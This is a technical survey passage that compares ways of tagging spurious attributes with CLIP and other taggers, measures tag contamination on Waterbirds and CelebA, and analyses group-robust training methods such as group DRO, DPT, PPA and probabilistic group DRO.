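Ghosal and Li attribute the low accuracy on waterbirds on land to ambiguous images that simple prompts can't capture, and they show Waterbirds pictures with both land and water in the background. But the benchmark's backgrounds for both classes come from the same kinds of scene, so unclear scenes should be about as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds. The bird itself must affect the tag, as the theoretical model of Setlur and colleagues predicts, perhaps by deciding it when the scene is unclear.

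Most of the images that CLIP mistagged are clear enough to tag correctly. A tagger that Ghosal and Li trained on labeled images got 92.8% of the waterbirds on land right, or about 52 of the 56. CLIP got five fewer.

### Taggers trained on labeled images

The trained taggers look better than CLIP when judged by recall alone. Ghosal and Li report accuracies for a supervised tagger, which learns only from labeled validation images, and for Nam and colleagues' semi-supervised tagger. They trained each with all 1,199 validation labels and with 5% of them. The contamination figures below are calculated from the accuracies and group sizes, as before.

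| Tagger | All images, correct | Waterbird on land: recall | Contamination | Landbird on water: recall | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labels | 97.0% | 83.9% | 28% | 88.6% | 37% |
| Supervised, all labels | 95.6% | 92.8% | 37% | 96.7% | 49% |
| Semi-supervised, all labels | 95.1% | 92.8% | 42% | 96.2% | 51% |
| Supervised, 5% of labels | 89.9% | 96.4% | 64% | 94.1% | 68% |
| Semi-supervised, 5% of labels | 86.3% | 91.1% | 58% | 95.1% | 77% |

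CLIP finds fewer of the minority images, but its minority groups have the highest precision. The supervised tagger with 5% of the labels has the highest recall on waterbirds on land, yet almost two thirds of the images it puts in that group have water backgrounds.

The trained taggers learned from the balanced validation set, which didn't teach them that waterbirds on land are rare. A stricter cut-off would make their minority groups smaller and cleaner. The table therefore compares the taggers as Ghosal and Li used them, and doesn't show whether CLIP's scores separate the two backgrounds better.

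Worst-group tagging accuracy would not have shown the difference, since it is 83.9% for CLIP and 83.7% for the semi-supervised tagger with 5% of the labels. But CLIP's worst group has 56 images, while the semi-supervised tagger's worst group, landbirds on land, has 3,498. The semi-supervised tagger's errors there put about 570 images into a group that should have 184.

### Three worst-group figures for one benchmark

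Published figures for CLIP's worst-group tagging accuracy on Waterbirds range from 72% to 91%, and the papers differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Paper | CLIP model | Prompts | Images | Worst group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | bird "in a forest" or "on water" | not stated | not stated | 72.0% |
| Ghosal and Li | not named | "land" or "water" | training set | waterbirds on land | 83.9% |
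| Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | bird "in front of" a forest or water | probably test set | probably landbirds | 90.6% |

Setlur and colleagues' figure of 90.55% is 2,042 out of 2,255. Both landbird groups in the test set have 2,255 images, and no other group size in the benchmark gives that percentage. So their worst group was almost certainly landbirds on one of the two backgrounds, whereas Ghosal and Li's was waterbirds on land.

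Jiang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 17.9%, 57.1%, 16.1% and 5.4% for the other methods they tested on Waterbirds. These correspond to 10, 32, 9 and 3 images out of 56, the number of waterbirds on land in the training set, so they come from that group. The 72.0% for CLIP doesn't match a whole number of images out of 56, or out of the 184 training landbirds on water, so it comes from either a different split or one of the two large training groups.

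If CLIP's worst group were the landbirds on land, a 28% error rate would add about 979 images to the 184 landbirds on water. If it were the waterbirds on water, the same rate would add about 296 to the 56 waterbirds on land. Either way, at least 84% of the images in the tagged minority group would have the wrong background tag. A constant offset between the two prompts could cause such errors, and a different cut-off would correct it.

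Sampling error also matters for the middle figure, Ghosal and Li's 83.9% (47 of 56). It is an exact count for their training set, but as an estimate of how well the same tagger would do on new waterbirds on land, it has a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 91%. That interval includes the figures from all three papers.

The gap between the other two papers is harder to dismiss because their figures are probably based on large groups. Both papers name the same architecture, but Setlur and colleagues cite both OpenAI's models and a later public family, so the trained weights may differ. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 with the same prompts changed the result by only four points, so the model is a less likely explanation for a gap of almost 19 points. The remaining explanations are the prompt wording and the data split, and nobody can separate their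 effects using the published numbers. A proper test would run each pair of prompts with each model on the training and test sets and report results for all four groups. This would take only one pass over the images per model.

### Clusters and classifier mistakes

Jiang and colleagues compared text prompts with the two approaches that don't name the attribute. The first runs k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the image vectors. The second, which they call "ERM confidence", uses an ordinary classifier's mistakes. The table shows worst-group tagging accuracy in percent.

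| Method | Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 |
| Text prompts | ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 95.8 | 84.9 |
| k-means | ViT-L/14 | 17.9 | 62.4 | 13.3 |
| k-means | ResNet-50 | 57.1 | 95.5 | 16.8 |
| ERM confidence | ViT-L/14 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 40.3 |
| ERM confidence | ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |

Text prompts score higher than clustering in every case, though clustering is almost as good on CelebA with ResNet-50, presumably because gender is the most obvious difference between the portraits in that model's vectors. On MetaShift, clustering scores far below the 50% expected from guessing. The two clusters probably correspond to cats and dogs, which would give nearly every outdoor cat and indoor dog the wrong tag.

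Even at CelebA's 97.1%, a group could contain many wrongly tagged images. If that figure applies to the training set, CLIP could have tagged up to 664 of the 22,880 blond women as men. These women would then make up a third of the group tagged as blond men, with about 1,347 correctly tagged men making up the rest. For MetaShift, *FairDropout* (2025) reports that the smallest training group has 196 images. The four figures for clustering and ERM confidence each correspond to a whole number of images out of 196, but the two for text prompts don't, so CLIP's worst group was probably not the smallest one on MetaShift either.

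The ERM confidence results depend heavily on how the classifier was trained. With ResNet-50, the classifier of Jiang and colleagues misclassified only three of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the method missed the other 53. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also used CLIP's ResNet-50 on the Waterbirds training set, but there Just Train Twice found 44 of the 56 images (78.6%). Just Train Twice uses training settings chosen to make the first classifier biased. A classifier that learns the training images too well makes no mistakes from which to infer the background.

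Zhu and colleagues' own method, PPA, makes the classifier more biased by removing what the image vectors contain about the class. They stack the text vectors of the class names as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and multiply each image vector by

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

PPA deletes every direction that the class names span. A linear classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on the background, and PPA treats the images it misclassifies as the minority groups. PPA found 45 of the waterbirds on land (80.4%), close to the 47 that CLIP found in Ghosal and Li's experiment. It requires the names of the classes but not of the attribute, which helps when the attribute is unknown.

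PPA's precision of 44.3% is not comparable with the contamination figures above. *Just Train Twice* (2021) defines precision as the share of all misclassified images, from both classes, that belong to the worst group, and Zhu and colleagues appear to follow that definition. A perfect background tagger would flag all 240 minority images, made up of 56 waterbirds on land (the worst group) and 184 landbirds on water, and its precision would be only 23%. PPA can score higher only by missing landbirds on water. Its figures imply that it flagged about 102 images in total, so it must have missed at least two thirds of the landbirds on water.

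Kim and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by comparing ROC curves, which plot the share of minority images found against the share of majority images wrongly included. They test three groups: blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Their B2T tags, made with CLIP's ResNet-50 and averaged prompts, outperform three other methods by a wide margin on all three groups. The other methods are the classifier confidence from Just Train Twice, Domino and Failure Direction. Domino fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to CLIP's image vectors and the classifier's predictions. Failure Direction trains a linear classifier on the image vectors to separate images the original classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

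Domino and Failure Direction also use CLIP's image vectors, so B2T's advantage must come largely from the text. Their task is also harder, because they look for whatever causes mistakes, while B2T looks for a background that a person has already confirmed from its keywords. Kim and colleagues call B2T's performance near-optimal, but a good ROC curve doesn't guarantee clean groups. Ghosal and Li's tagger finds 84% of waterbirds on land and wrongly includes 1.7% of the others. This puts it close to the ideal corner of the ROC plot, yet 28% of the images in the tagged group don't belong there.

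Other ways of inferring groups have had mixed results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that a classifier relied on. SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect on one artificial dataset of squares but too poor to use on some other datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes GIC, which trains an attribute classifier using a second dataset with different group proportions. GIC needs no description of the attribute, but the user has to find such a dataset.

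### Errors in the true labels

Some disagreements between tags and true labels may be due to the labels. In Waterbirds, the background label records the category of the scene the makers pasted the bird onto, which may not match what a viewer sees. A picture from the lake category may show mostly the wooded shore, or the bird may cover most of the water. A tag of "land" then counts as an error even though many people would agree with it.

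Class labels in Waterbirds can also be ambiguous, for example when a landbird is pasted onto a lake with ducks. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) therefore rebuilt the dataset without the background photographs that already contained birds. Those birds could affect background tags too.

Nobody has relabeled the Waterbirds backgrounds by eye and recounted CLIP's errors, so it is unknown how much wrong labels affect the count. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) suggests that they could matter, since every family of models scored higher on ImageNet's corrected labels than on the original ones. On Waterbirds, 18 wrong images are enough to contaminate a group by 28%, so a few questionable labels would noticeably change that figure.

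### How many tags to check by hand

If a new dataset has no attribute labels, the user has to check the tags by hand on a sample of images. A random sample would contain very few minority images, so it is better to sample each tagged group separately. The person checking should see the images in random order, with the tags hidden, and be able to answer "unclear".

Contamination is the easier quantity to estimate, since it requires only images from the tagged minority groups. For a margin of error $e$ at 95% confidence, the number of images to check is about

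$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,c(1-c)}{e^2}$$

With $c$ around 30%, that means checking 81 images for a margin of ten percentage points and 323 for a margin of five. Small groups need fewer. All 65 images tagged as waterbirds on land can be checked, which leaves no sampling error. Checking 100 of the 257 images tagged as landbirds on water would give an estimate of 37%, plus or minus about seven points.

Recall is harder because the missed images are scattered through the large groups. Suppose the user has checked the whole tagged minority group and found $a$ correct images. They then check $m$ of the $N$ images that the tagger put in the other group of the same class, and find $k$ that belong to the minority. The estimated recall is

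$$\hat r=\frac{a}{a+Nk/m}$$

For waterbirds, $a$ is 47 and $N$ is 1,048. A random sample of 200 would contain about two missed images, which gives an estimated recall of 82%. But the 95% interval for two out of 200 runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the number of missed images could be from two to 37, and recall from 56% to 96%. Even if the sample contained no missed images, the rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, or 19 images.

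Checking the images closest to the cut-off first is more efficient. Suppose seven of the nine missed waterbirds are among the 200 closest images, and a random sample of 200 from the remaining 848 contains none. The interval for recall then narrows to between 68% and 87%, and the user can correct the seven tags. The random sample is still necessary because the model may tag some images wrongly with high confidence.

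| Tagged group | Size | Images to check |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 65 | all |
| Landbird on water | 257 | 100 at random |
| Waterbird on water | 1,048 | 200 nearest the cut-off, 200 at random from the rest |
| Landbird on land | 3,425 | 200 nearest the cut-off, 200 at random from the rest |

This plan takes 965 checks, a fifth of the Waterbirds training set. The precision of the estimates depends mainly on the number of checks, not the size of the dataset, so the same number would give similar precision on CelebA while covering only 0.6% of its training set. A user who can do only the checks in the first two rows can still report contamination, but should report recall as unknown.

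A useful report gives counts along with percentages. For example, it might state that all 65 images tagged "waterbird on land" were checked and 18 of the tags were wrong, and that recall was 82% (interval 56% to 96%), estimated by checking 200 of 1,048 images. It should also name the model weights, the exact prompts, the cut-off and the split. To estimate overall accuracy, the user has to weight each tagged group's accuracy by the group's size, because the sample deliberately over-represents the minority groups.

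### Tagging time

Tagging with CLIP is fast because it needs no training. Ghosal and Li report 0.2 hours for Waterbirds and 0.6 hours for CelebA, compared with 7.3 and 5.2 hours for the semi-supervised tagger. On the text benchmarks, where CLIP doesn't apply, the semi-supervised tagger took 12.4 hours for MultiNLI and 22.8 for CivilComments.

The tagging times are only a rough guide. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, but tagging it took only three times as long. Fixed overhead such as loading the model may explain part of this, and so may a difference in hardware. According to one appendix of the paper, all the timing runs used the same graphics card, a Quadro RTX 5000, but according to another, the CelebA experiments used a faster A100.

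At five seconds per image, the 965 checks above would take about 80 minutes, longer than CLIP needs to tag all of CelebA. Checking is also the step a user is most likely to skip.

Models that generate text are slower. Kim and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per caption for ClipCap and 1.90 seconds for LLaVA, a multimodal chat model from 2023, on an RTX 3090. At LLaVA's speed, the Waterbirds training set would take two and a half hours and CelebA 86 hours. These estimates are high, because a one-word answer takes less time than a caption and newer hardware is faster. The user could also give the chat model only the doubtful images, such as the 322 that CLIP tagged as minority images in Waterbirds, which would take about ten minutes.

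### Newer models as taggers

Most of the published accuracies by group are for OpenAI's original CLIP models. Sarridis and colleagues surveyed 194 models, and Setlur and colleagues ran an experiment with GPT-4V on chest drains, but neither team counted how many attribute tags were correct.

The closest evidence on multimodal chat models comes from class recognition. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* measured how accuracy on ImageNet changes for unusual images. Accuracy on stylized depictions fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points for chat models and by 9.8 for EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier. Accuracy on images with readable text rose by 6 to 16 points for chat models and CLIP-style models but fell by 6.7 for EfficientNetV2. Models that can read should be good at tagging watermarks or printed markers on X-rays, but reading could also cause errors if a caption inside the picture mentions a different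 background.

A current chat model would probably recognize a forest or a lake at least as well as the original CLIP, but producing clean groups also requires extreme reliability on ordinary images. Even if the model found all 56 waterbirds on land, it could mistag at most six of the 1,057 waterbirds on water while keeping contamination of the smaller group below 10%. That requires 99.4% accuracy on the common group.

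Comparing a new tagger with CLIP takes fewer true labels than measuring the new tagger's accuracy on its own. When the attribute has two values, exactly one tagger is right on each image where they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong where they agree. Checking only the disagreements therefore gives the exact difference in the number of correct tags. If the taggers disagree on 150 images and the new one is right on 110 of them, CLIP is right on the other 40, so the new tagger has 70 more correct tags. The user should count disagreements separately for each class and each direction of disagreement, because a new tagger could tag 70 more landbirds correctly and still mistag some of the few waterbirds on land that CLIP got right.

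## Training with hard tags

A hard tag puts each image in exactly one group. An image with class label $y_i$ and tag $\hat a_i$ goes in group $\hat g_i=(y_i,\hat a_i)$, and group sizes are counted from these assignments. Training then proceeds as if the assignments were correct. The published methods differ in how they weight the groups and in how much of the network they train.

### The group DRO update

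Sagawa and colleagues update the group weights and the model in alternation. Every group starts with the same weight $q_g$, and each step of training does the following:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an image from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that image.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, then divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

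The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. In practice, each step uses a batch of images. Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.01 and the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other three groups. After 100 draws from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land rises from 25% to 69%. Because the factors multiply, past losses continue to affect the weight. The weight starts to fall only when other groups have higher losses.

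The group weights stop changing once the network fits every training image, because $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$ is then close to 1 for every group. A strong penalty on large network weights, or early stopping, prevents this.

The group-size adjustment deals with another problem, which is that a model's loss on new images exceeds its training loss by more in small groups. It adds a term that shrinks with group size:

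$$\min_\theta\max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

With $C=2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps favoring the waterbirds until their loss is about 0.23 lower than the landbirds' loss. Tagging errors barely affect the term itself, which would be 0.25 for the 65 images that CLIP tagged as waterbirds on land in Ghosal and Li's experiment.

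Weighting groups by their loss matters when the hardest group is not the smallest, as Setlur and colleagues report for CXR-Drain, their chest X-ray dataset. Weighting by size alone would then favor images from the smallest group over those from the hardest.

### Weights from group size and error

Jiang and colleagues combine group size and error in one formula. Their method is called DPT, for Debiased Prompt Tuning. It first gives each image in group $g$ the weight

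$$\hat w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\right]$$

where $N_g$ is the group's size and $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct class in that group. The setting $\eta$ controls how much extra weight a difficult group gets. At $\eta=0$, the formula is plain group-balanced reweighting.

DPT then rescales the weights within each class and averages them with the previous ones:

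$$\hat w_g\leftarrow\frac{\hat w_g}{\sum_{k\in G(y)}N_k\hat w_k},\qquad w_g\leftarrow(1-m)\,w_g+m\,\hat w_g$$

$G(y)$ contains the groups of the same class, and $m$ is 0.3. After the rescaling, each class has a total weight of 1. Group size cancels out, so a group's share of that total depends only on how well the model does on each group of the class.

Take the waterbirds with $\eta=5$, and suppose the model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.6 on land and 0.9 on water.

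| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 56 | 1,057 |
| $\exp[5(1-\bar p_g)]$ | 7.39 | 1.65 |
| Share of the class's weight | 82% | 18% |
| Share after one update from 50% each | 60% | 40% |

When the groups have equal shares, one waterbird on land counts as much as 19 on water. After this update it counts as much as 28, and if the probabilities stayed the same, it would eventually count as much as 85. With $\eta=10$, the land group's share would approach 95%. A very large $\eta$ would give almost all the weight to the harder group, which may be why such values were harmful in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

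DPT differs from group DRO in two ways. It can't move weight between classes, so waterbirds keep half of the total even if both groups of waterbirds are harder than the landbirds. It also reduces the influence of old errors by 30% with each update.

DPT needs the moving average because it estimates the weights from one batch at a time. A random batch of 64 Waterbirds images contains no waterbirds on land 47% of the time. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they handle a missing group. They could avoid the problem by occasionally computing $\bar p_g$ over the whole training set, which would take little compute because they store all the image vectors in advance.

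### From a whole network to a few prompt vectors

Kim and colleagues' method, DRO-B2T, runs group DRO on tags made from B2T keywords, training all layers of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On Waterbirds, they train for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and try eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and group-size adjustment $C$, with $C$ between 0 and 5. On CelebA, they train for 50 epochs with a single setting and no group-size adjustment. Zhao and colleagues also train all layers of a ResNet-50 for Lg-DRO.

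Setlur and colleagues' method, Prompting for Robustness (PfR), uses group DRO to train only a linear layer on CLIP's frozen image vectors. For the text tasks, they train the layer on top of a RoBERTa language model that they had already fine-tuned on the task.

DPT leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains part of the prompt. It builds on a method called CoOp, which replaces words such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors:

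$$t_i=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,c_i]$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector for the name of class $i$, and the other vectors are learned. Prediction works as in zero-shot classification. On Waterbirds, DPT learns six vectors of 512 numbers each, or about 3,000 parameters, compared with 25.6 million in a ResNet-50. Once the image vectors are stored, training takes 4.7 minutes on Waterbirds and 9.3 on CelebA.

Training so few parameters doesn't prevent reliance on the spurious attribute. With CLIP ViT-L/14 on CelebA, ordinary CoOp lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.9% to 23.9%, while raising average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.4%. DPT reached 88.4% in the worst group and 89.7% on average. Both methods train the same kind of prompt, so the weights account for the difference in results.

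### Results beside true group labels

The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of training on tags with that of group DRO on true labels. The first three methods use group DRO on the tags, and DPT uses its own weighting.

| Method | Waterbirds, tags | Waterbirds, true labels | CelebA, tags | CelebA, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-B2T | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 89.9 ± 1.3 | 90.4 ± 0.9 | 90.0 ± 1.5 |
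| Lg-DRO | 89.6 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| PfR | 91.1 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| DPT, ViT-L/14 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.9 |

The differences for DRO-B2T are too small to be meaningful. The 0.4-point difference on CelebA corresponds to less than one of the 180 blond men in the test set, and the 0.8-point difference on Waterbirds corresponds to about five of 642 waterbirds. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 points on CelebA and 0.8 on Waterbirds.

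The spreads are uncertain. For what appears to be the same CelebA experiment, Kim and colleagues report 90.37 ± 0.32 in their appendix and a spread almost three times as large in the main paper. The appendix figure fits three runs that classified 163, 163 and 162 blond men correctly.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. Their CelebA figures correspond to whole numbers of correctly classified blond men, 160 with tags and 165 with true labels, so they probably come from single runs. If single runs vary by about 1.5 points, as the true-label figure quoted by Kim and colleagues suggests, the gap of 2.8 points could be chance. But true labels also led by four men with ResNet-18 and by two with a small vision transformer, which makes it more likely that tags do slightly reduce accuracy on CelebA. Lg-DRO's lead of 0.9 points on Waterbirds is well within the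 expected variation.

PfR probably does worse with tags than with true labels. Setlur and colleagues don't report the variation between runs either, but true labels did better on all four tasks, by 2.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.7 on CelebA, 2.4 on CivilComments and 0.3 on MultiNLI. A linear layer on fixed vectors should also vary less between runs than a whole network. The loss is still small, since PfR with tags achieved between 87% and 98% of the improvement over ERM that true labels brought.

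DPT's results are harder to interpret because DPT differs from the comparison method in both its labels and its weighting. Jiang and colleagues tested six image-text models on three datasets. DPT scored higher than group DRO with true labels in nine comparisons and lower in seven, with one tie. These counts exclude ALIGN on MetaShift, where the group DRO entry repeats the Waterbirds figures and must be a copying error. In a test that changed only the source of the labels, the results with tags and with true labels were also within two points of each other.

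### Whether tags can beat true labels

Kim and colleagues suggest that DRO-B2T performed better because the true labels contain errors. Some background labels in Waterbirds may be wrong, but chance is enough to explain a difference this small.

The comparison was also uneven because Kim and colleagues took the true-label figures from the Correct-n-Contrast paper instead of training with true labels themselves under the same settings. Such figures vary between papers. For Group DRO with true labels and a ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues report 88.7% on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues report 91.4%. Zhao and colleagues also report lower scores for DRO-B2T than Kim and colleagues do, at 88.9% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA. The CelebA score is more than three points lower.

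Kim and colleagues' appendix points the other way. It compares tags with true labels on MetaShift's cats and dogs while varying the share of minority images. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Minority share | ERM | Group DRO on tags | Group DRO on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50.0 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| 6% | 47.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| 1% | 37.5 | 51.6 | 52.6 |

True labels did better than the tags in all three rows. They also did better in two of three comparisons on a version with ten classes, but even true labels improved on ERM by less than four points there, which left little room for the tags to improve on it. A proper test of the idea would require relabeling the Waterbirds backgrounds by eye, then training on the original labels, the corrected labels and the tags, with the same settings and several runs for each.

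The appendix also tests a meaningless keyword. On CelebA, adding "face" to "man" changed worst-group accuracy from 90.4% to 90.0%. Kim and colleagues argue that a meaningless word splits the images at random, and that random subsets don't affect group DRO because their losses are the same on average.

That argument works for large groups. CelebA has 1,387 blond men in its training set, so half of them would still have a stable average loss. A random half of the waterbirds on land would have only 28 images. A word that matched five images would create a group whose loss depended mostly on chance, and group DRO could give that group as much weight as any other. A result from one word on one large dataset is not enough to show that users can skip checking the keywords.

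### Groups with few or no images

Regrouping can change how much each training image counts, but it can't add new ones. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, two of the four groups are empty. Group DRO and reweighting can then only balance the two classes, and a classifier that uses only the background can still label every training image correctly.

The tags may hide this problem. Suppose all 1,113 waterbirds in the training set were on water and all 3,682 landbirds were on land. At Ghosal and Li's error rates, CLIP would still tag about 19 waterbirds as on land and about 99 landbirds as on water. The user would see four groups of plausible sizes, but every image in the two minority groups would be mistagged. Group DRO could then give much of the weight to 19 pictures of waterbirds on water. Checking the tagged minority images by hand would quickly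 reveal the problem.

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) built a version of Waterbirds with no minority images in the training or validation set and a balanced test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, ordinary training | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the network, ordinary training | 72.6 | 23.8 |
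| Deep Feature Reweighting | 91.3 | not tested |
| Ordinary training on new composites | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| BAP | 92.1 | 91.8 |

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. Zaazou and Thomas left it out at 100% because earlier work had shown that it fails without minority images. They didn't test group DRO, which has the same problem.

Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP) creates the missing combinations of bird and background. It cuts out a bird, pastes it onto many random backgrounds and averages CLIP's vectors for the resulting images, so that the effects of the individual backgrounds largely cancel. It then trains the image encoder to give the bird this average vector on any background. The last step trains an ordinary linear classifier on the encoder's output, without group labels.

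Much of the improvement comes from the new images. Ordinary training on the same composites raised worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 71.4%, though with a spread of 6.9 points between runs. BAP's result on Waterbirds is somewhat inflated because BAP makes its composites from the same collections of birds and scenes that the benchmark's makers used. On real photographs of two pairs of similar birds, again with a perfect correlation in training, BAP still improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over CLIP's original encoder.

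BAP needs cut-out objects, but not many. With 50 birds pasted onto enough backgrounds, it stayed within 3% of its full performance. Rough rectangular cut-outs lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.5%. BAP can't help on CelebA, because a person's hair can't be cut out and pasted onto someone of a different gender.

An image generator might fill such a gap, since a prompt can name any combination of class and attribute. Zhao and colleagues use Stable Diffusion to generate minority images from prompts such as "a photo of a {class} in {attribute}", then train with ERM. They keep a generated image only if it matches the prompt better than the real minority images do on average. An empty group has no real images from which to compute that average, so the user would need a different threshold. On the standard Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks, the method reached 87.3% and 86.8%, about two points below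 Lg-DRO on each.

Regrouping also helps less when a group is small. With 1% minority images on MetaShift, even true labels gave only 52.6%, perhaps because so few images may not cover the variety of the group. Some reliance on the background remains even at 5%. When Kim and colleagues applied B2T to a Waterbirds classifier trained with group DRO on true labels, the score of "forest" among its misclassified waterbirds fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. The scores for "beach" and "seagull" among landbirds fell much further. The landbird minority group has 184 images, while the waterbird one has 56.

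### Recent methods that don't name the attribute

Zhu and colleagues start from different groups but also train on hard labels. As described earlier, their method PPA treats the images that a deliberately biased classifier gets wrong as minority groups. It then trains a linear layer on CLIP's frozen vectors to predict the group instead of the class, with the loss

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{\exp\left(h_g(x)+\alpha\ln\beta_g\right)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\left(h_{g'}(x)+\alpha\ln\beta_{g'}\right)}$$

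where $h_g(x)$ is the layer's score for group $g$, $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training images, and $\alpha$ is close to 1. For a group with 1.2% of the images, $\ln\beta_g$ is −4.4, so the layer has to learn a higher score to make up for the handicap. PPA drops the handicap after training and adds up the weight vectors of each class's groups, which leaves an ordinary classifier.

Zhu and colleagues present this classifier as optimal for the average error over groups. The optimal rule adds the groups' probabilities, each divided by the group's share. PPA instead adds their logarithms, which lets it merge the weight vectors but generally gives a different rule.

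With CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, removing the handicap lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.3% to 54.4%. Replacing the inferred groups with true ones raised it from 84.3% to only 86.8%. The loss could use text-based tags just as easily, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try that.

DPT and PPA use the same two CLIP models, so their results are easier to compare than most. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with each paper's own figures for group DRO on true labels.

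| Method | ResNet-50: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ViT-L/14: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT, text-based tags | 81.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| PPA, inferred groups | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Group DRO, Jiang and colleagues | 83.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Group DRO, Zhu and colleagues | 75.1 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.9 |

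PPA scores higher than DPT in every column, but part of its lead comes from training a linear layer rather than prompt vectors. When Zhu and colleagues trained prompt vectors with ResNet-50, PPA scored 83.0%, 90.0% and 89.0%, and its lead shrank to between zero and two points. The two group DRO rows differ by as much as 8.6 points, far more than DPT and PPA do, so small differences between papers are unreliable.

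These results weaken the case for text-based tags on the standard benchmarks, where the attribute to remove is also the one a biased classifier relies on most. Naming the attribute should matter more when the data contain several shortcuts and the user wants to remove a weaker one, but neither paper tests this.

*SAGE*, a 2026 method by Luo, Zhao and Liu (unrelated to the prompt search of the same name mentioned earlier), needs neither an attribute name nor group labels. It clusters CLIP's image vectors within each class and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to generate images of each cluster. It then doubles the training set by adding generated images, mostly from rare clusters, and trains a ResNet-50 with ERM. Finally, it retrains the last layer on generated images balanced across clusters.

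*SAGE* reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, which is 1.2 and 4.7 points below DRO-B2T's published figures. The comparison may favor DRO-B2T, because *SAGE* uses no group labels at any stage, while Kim and colleagues choose the best training epoch by worst-group validation accuracy and don't state whether those validation groups are true or tagged. *SAGE*'s 79.1% on MetaShift is not comparable with the figures above, because it comes from the task that tests on images of animals on shelves.

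Most of *SAGE*'s gain appears to come from balancing the last layer rather than from the extra training images. Without the final retraining, worst-group accuracy was 77.5% on Waterbirds and 49.8% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for ERM. Two of the rare clusters on Waterbirds, which showed birds on the unusual background, had only 25 images each. The generator can therefore work from very few examples, but *SAGE* generates images for each cluster only in the class that cluster came from, so it would not add images to a group that has none.

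## Training with soft, similarity-based group weights

Hard tagging assigns the same label to an image with a 51% probability of land as to one with a 99% probability. Ghosal and Li instead train on the probabilities themselves using probabilistic group DRO (PG-DRO), in which one image can belong partly to two groups.

### The PG-DRO objective

Each image has a known class label, so a waterbird can only belong to the two waterbird groups. If the tagger gives land a probability of 0.7, the image belongs 70% to waterbirds on land and 30% to waterbirds on water. With $p_{ig}$ for the probability that image $i$ belongs to group $g$, PG-DRO solves

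$$\min_\theta\max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i p_{ig}$$

The probability $p_{ig}$ scales the image's loss. The soft group size $\tilde n_g$ is the sum of the probabilities, so ten images that each have a 10% probability of land count as one image. Dividing by $\tilde n_g$ makes the first term a weighted average loss. The second term is the group-size adjustment from group DRO, with the soft size in place of a count. Ghosal and Li found that setting $C=2$ in this term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5.1 points over $C=0$. If every probability is 0 or 1, the soft size is an ordinary count and the objective is the same as group DRO.

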